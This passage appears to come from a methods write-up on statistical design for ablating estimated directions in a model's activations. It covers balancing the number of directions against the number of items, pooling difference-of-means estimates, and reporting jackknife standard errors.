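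### Cost, and averaging the estimates

Eight directions tested on 400 items require 3,200 responses, plus 400 without ablation and those for the controls. Spending the same 3,200 responses on one direction would give a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 2.5 for eight. For a fixed number of responses, the variance is lowest when

K/J = σ_D²/σ_I²

In this example the ratio is 1 to 100, which works out to about six directions and 560 items. The minimum is quite flat, so eight directions and 400 items do almost as well. Estimating the extra directions usually takes little computation, because the model only has to process each example once. Sorting the examples by the model's own behaviour takes more, since the model must first generate a response to each one.

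Researchers can also average the K estimates. If the samples are the same size, averaging the differences of means gives the same vector as pooling all the examples. With eight samples, the noise ratio falls from 0.25 to about 0.03, and the share of the target component removed rises from 80% to 97%. If the effect grows when researchers use the pooled direction, that suggests estimation error was hiding part of it.

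The pooled direction is still only one estimate, so its effect should be reported alongside the separate effects. The jackknife, which leaves out one sample at a time, gives a standard error for that effect but requires eight more ablations. Pooling works best when the estimates differ only through sampling error. If they come from prompts with different population directions, the average may not represent any of those directions well.
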